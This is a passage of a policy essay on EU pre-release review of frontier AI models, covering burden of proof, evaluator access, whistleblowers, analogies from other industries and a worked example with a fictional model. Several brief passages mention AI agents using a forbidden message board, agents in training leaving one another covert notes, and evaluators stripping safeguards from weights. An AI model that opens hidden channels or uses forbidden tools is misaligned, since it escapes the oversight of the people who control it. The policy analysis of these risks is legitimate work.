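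Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can already keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the AI Act. But officials must already suspect a problem to use this power, and they may not receive the first detailed report on a model until launch day.

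### The burden of proof

When the evidence can't establish whether a model exceeds a legal limit on risk, the provider can release the model if the regulator has to prove a breach, but not if the provider has to prove compliance. Evidence on catastrophic risk is usually this inconclusive, so the burden of proof would decide many of the difficult cases.

Putting the burden of proof on the provider means holding back some models that are in fact safe. If the law demanded certainty, critics could rightly object that the rule amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove a model safe. Aircraft regulators don't demand certainty. They set requirements, and the manufacturer plans experiments to show that it meets each one. *Certified Safe* proposes the same for AI, but says the main obstacles include writing a comprehensive list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them. No list can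 be comprehensive for emergent harms.

The provider must also not be free to choose what counts as proof. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a provider decides what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody makes it disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. That would be a useful start, but under a real burden of proof the regulator would have to make some of the choices itself.

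### Evaluators with access to the model

An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product may see the model refuse harmful requests but can't tell how easily someone could undo the refusals. With access to the model's weights, the evaluator can train the refusals away and measure what the model would do for someone who stole it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta, which tested how readily its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests but did not account for how cheaply others could remove its safeguards.

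The Commission's regulation gives it strong powers of access. The Commission can demand source code, weights and access to the machines that host a model, up to everything the provider's employees can reach. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what officials were testing. In comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that the type of access affects both the rigour of an evaluation and how far others can trust it.

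Judging a company requires more than access to its model. In June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a hacking test, and they let it continue. The mistake lay in the company's procedures, so no test of the model would have revealed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for third-party assessment of safety and security practices as well.

The main difficulty is finding people who are both expert and independent. Many of the best candidates have worked for AI companies or hope to. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. Each additional person with access to a model's weights also gives spies another way to steal them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, according to Martino Lena. The weights could then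 stay in the building, but inspectors who spend years alongside a company's staff may come to see the risks as the company does.

### Publication and reports from staff

The law could require the provider to publish its assessment before releasing the model, leaving out passages that would help an attacker. Someone other than the provider would approve the cuts. The public could learn, for example, how many people took part in a test of the model's virology skills and how they did, but not which instructions got past the filters.

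Even a careful summary can reveal information useful to criminals. If a report ranks one model far above its rivals at attacking power grids, criminals can learn from it which one to try. The regulator could delay publishing such a passage until the provider had repaired the weakness. It could also let a few outside scientists read the full text in confidence. Similarly, when a company faces a fine, the Commission's regulation lets the company's named outside lawyers and experts read unredacted files under strict terms.

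Employees often know what a report leaves out. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A law could make such agreements unenforceable against employees who take concerns to the regulator, and forbid companies from retaliating against them.

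Protecting employees who report risks is probably the least burdensome of the six changes. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the forbidden message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and one protected report could have alerted a regulator. Officials would have to sort real warnings from mistakes and grudges. Companies may also fear that staff will give away trade secrets. Protecting only reports to the regulator would address most of that concern, but employees would have no other protected way to report a risk if the regulator ignored them.

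### What nuclear power, medicine and construction add

Other industries settled these questions long ago in different ways. In all three procedures below, staff who report problems rely mostly on separate laws for protection.

| | Nuclear safety case (UK) | Approval of medicines (US) | Environmental impact assessment (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any nuclear installation | Any new medicine | Listed types of project, and others that authorities select |
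| Standstill | The regulator can require its consent before key steps | No sale before approval | No construction before consent |
| Burden of proof | On the operator | On the manufacturer | The developer supplies the report, but the authority may accept the harm |
| Outside checks | Specialist inspectors | Officials who review trial data and inspect factories | Public bodies, the public and courts |
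| Publication | Rarely in full | After approval, without trade secrets | Before the decision |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced it for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In its DPIA, the fictional hospital rated the risk of bad medical advice 4 for severity and 2 for likelihood. In a safety case, it would claim that its nurses will catch dangerous answers in time, explain why, and attach trial results. A critic could then challenge a specific step in the argument, for instance by asking what happens when only one nurse is on duty at three in the morning.

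Aircraft engineers can back such arguments with known failure rates. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* describes the European standard for large aircraft, which limits the chance of a failure that could destroy a plane to one in a billion. If each of three hydraulic systems fails once in 1,000 flight hours, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is one in a billion. AI developers have no parts with known, independent failure rates, and three monitors built on the same language model might all treat the same false statement as true.

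Feakins and colleagues find that frontier AI safety cases also depart from established practice in how they justify safety. Developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because they found no serious problem when testing it. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An established safety case covers a system from development to retirement, so an AI developer would also have to justify its training methods.

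Safety cases can become paperwork too, which engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the fleet had flown for some 30 years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence.

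Nuclear law adds a way to pay for accidents. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), nuclear liability rules often make the operator liable, cap how much it must pay, and require insurance or a government guarantee, and researchers are studying these rules as a model for handling liability for AI catastrophes.

Drug approval adds a decision by someone other than the manufacturer. *Certified Safe* recounts how, in 1937, an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and over 100 people died. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and amendments in 1962 required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. The effectiveness requirement resembles the DPIA's necessity test, because a drug that does no good can't justify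 its side effects.

Drug companies can usually run trials on people much like their future patients, but AI developers can't run a trial of an epidemic. They can measure whether a model helps beginners with harmless laboratory tasks, but unlike a drug, the model may behave differently because it is being tested, and users may try to persuade it to cause harm. AI test results are also less stable. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which the wording of questions or the structure of a test substantially changed the results, and another study in which the same test gave noisy results over ten runs.

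Environmental impact assessment also gives the public and the courts a role. Under EU law, the developer of a motorway or power station publishes a report, people have at least 30 days to comment, and the authority must take the results into account before it approves the project. Environmental groups and members of the public with a sufficient interest can challenge the decision in court. This would suit severe AI risks, because almost anyone could be among the victims. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the controller largely decides whether to consult anyone.

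People commenting on an unreleased model have no access to it and must rely on the developer's edited report, whereas people commenting on a planned motorway can visit the site, count the birds and measure the traffic. Judges can check whether a developer considered alternatives and answered its critics, but they are less able to evaluate a virology test. US law on environmental impact assessments also doesn't require a good decision. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that it prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" action.

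The procedure is also slow. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that US environmental impact statements completed from 2010 to 2018 took four and a half years on average. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended. The public could have more influence by commenting once a year on the limits and tests that apply to all models, with a short comment period for each release.

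### Who would check the companies' claims?

All these procedures need officials who can check whether a company's statements are true. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked for this capacity in the second request of their open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk, their first request was for full enforcement of the EU's frontier AI rules, in which the Commission would follow its requests for information with stronger steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the letter.

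Inspectors can check a declaration about computing power if they can see the data centre's records. Suppose a provider declares a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. According to its records, 20,000 chips ran for 60 days, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That comes to about 4 × 10^25 operations, more than four times the declared figure, so the inspectors can ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. Checking test results takes more work, because somebody has to run the tests again.

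The AI Office has few people to do this. In mid-2026 it employed more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to commissioner Henna Virkkunen (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model, also supports the Commission. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit's staff at 36.

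How many models the unit can test depends on the work each review takes as well as on staff numbers. Suppose a full review takes six people ten weeks. Fifteen reviews a year would take 900 person-weeks, or about 20 people working full time, which is half the unit. Sixty reviews would take about 80 people, twice its current staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement, and that the technical know-how was still developing.

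Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, over double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and that at least two people moved from the AI Office to the institute in 2025. Data protection authorities also struggle to keep specialists, so a law that adds reviews without adding staff would probably run into the same problem.

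### The case against a power to block

Many European founders and scientists think the EU already regulates too much. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 leaders in science, technology and business, lists "Simplification over Suffocation" as its first priority. It warns that Europe competes with a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power. A review of a few frontier models would not directly affect most European start-ups, but those that build on such models would get them later than their American competitors.

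Licensing can also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. A $10 million review would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion, but 20% for one with $50 million. Exempting small companies doesn't solve this, because their models can be just as dangerous. The government could pay for the tests instead. Paskov and colleagues suggest that software which lets different organisations run the same evaluations would reduce the pressure towards market concentration.

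Reviews also give more people access to secrets. A regulator that stored the weights and the worst test results of every frontier model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Evaluators should therefore work on the provider's premises where possible, and the regulator should keep only what it needs to explain its decision.

A government with the power to block AI models can use it for reasons unrelated to safety. When the US government cut off non-US users from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Fortune (2026) described the administration as restricting and selectively releasing frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal would make misuse harder. But officials can also approve a dangerous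 model because their army wants it. The company will not appeal against an approval, so outsiders need the right to sue, as they have under environmental law.

The most serious objection is that someone may release an equally dangerous model elsewhere. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. But a company could skip the European market, and an epidemic that began elsewhere would not stop at the border. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that Chinese models dominate open-weight AI and thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate.

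Blocking a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one, but blocking a model that is ahead of everything available gives defenders time to prepare, even if others catch up within a year. Only an international agreement would achieve more. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The US government opposes international regulation, and without the United States such a body would have no power over many of the leading developers.

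### A procedure for an invented model

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, wants to train a model called Tarn 4 in 2028 under a law that includes all six changes. The steps before and during training are adapted from *Certified Safe*, which took most of them from aircraft certification.

| Date in 2028 | Step | Does it come from the DPIA? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Tarn notifies the regulator of a planned training run of 4 × 10^25 operations | No |
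| 31 January | Tarn describes the model and explains why it needs each risky capability and type of access | Yes, with the necessity test adapted |
| 28 February | The regulator sets the limits, agrees the tests with Tarn and authorises training | No |
| March to June | Tarn trains the model, with checks at every quarter of the run and before any internet access | No |
| 3 July | Tarn submits its list of risks and safeguards, with its safety adviser's opinion | Yes |
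| 3 July | Tarn submits a safety case and publishes an edited version | No |
| 3 July to 11 September | Standstill: evaluators test the model, and the public can comment for 30 days | No, beyond a weak duty to seek views |
| 11 September | The regulator decides and gives written reasons, which Tarn and outsiders can challenge in court | No: Article 36 provides for advice |
| After release | Tarn reviews the assessment when the risk changes | Yes, with fixed triggers added |

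In May an engineer notices that agents in training are leaving one another notes. A manager wants to wait for the next scheduled check, so the engineer tells the regulator, as the law allows. The regulator halts training for nine days while Tarn finds and closes the route.

During the standstill, evaluators ask 120 beginners to attempt a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as making a virus. Forty use only the internet, and five succeed. Forty use Tarn 4 with its normal filters, and six succeed. The last forty use a copy whose safeguards the evaluators have removed, and 18 succeed.

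The regulator refuses open release of the weights because of the third result. Anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards too, and Tarn's necessity test found only a few dozen research groups that needed the weights.

With the filters, only one more person succeeded than with the internet alone. But with groups this small, the true increase in the success rate could be as high as about 18 percentage points, at 95% confidence, which is above the ten-point limit the regulator had set in February. Tarn has to prove that the increase is within the limit, and it has not done so. If the success rates stayed the same, it would need about 160 people in each group to prove this.

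The regulator therefore permits a conditional release for one year. Tarn may offer the model on its own servers, to 100,000 customers for the first three months. It must block advanced virology for everyone except vetted laboratories, and the evaluators try to break that block before the launch. Tarn must also send the regulator monthly reports of unusual patterns, because the tests covered only harms that someone had anticipated.

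In December Tarn wants to let the model work unsupervised for a day at a time instead of an hour. The law lists longer unsupervised work as a trigger, so Tarn has to test the change and wait for an answer before switching it on. The block on virology stays in place until Tarn passes the larger trial.
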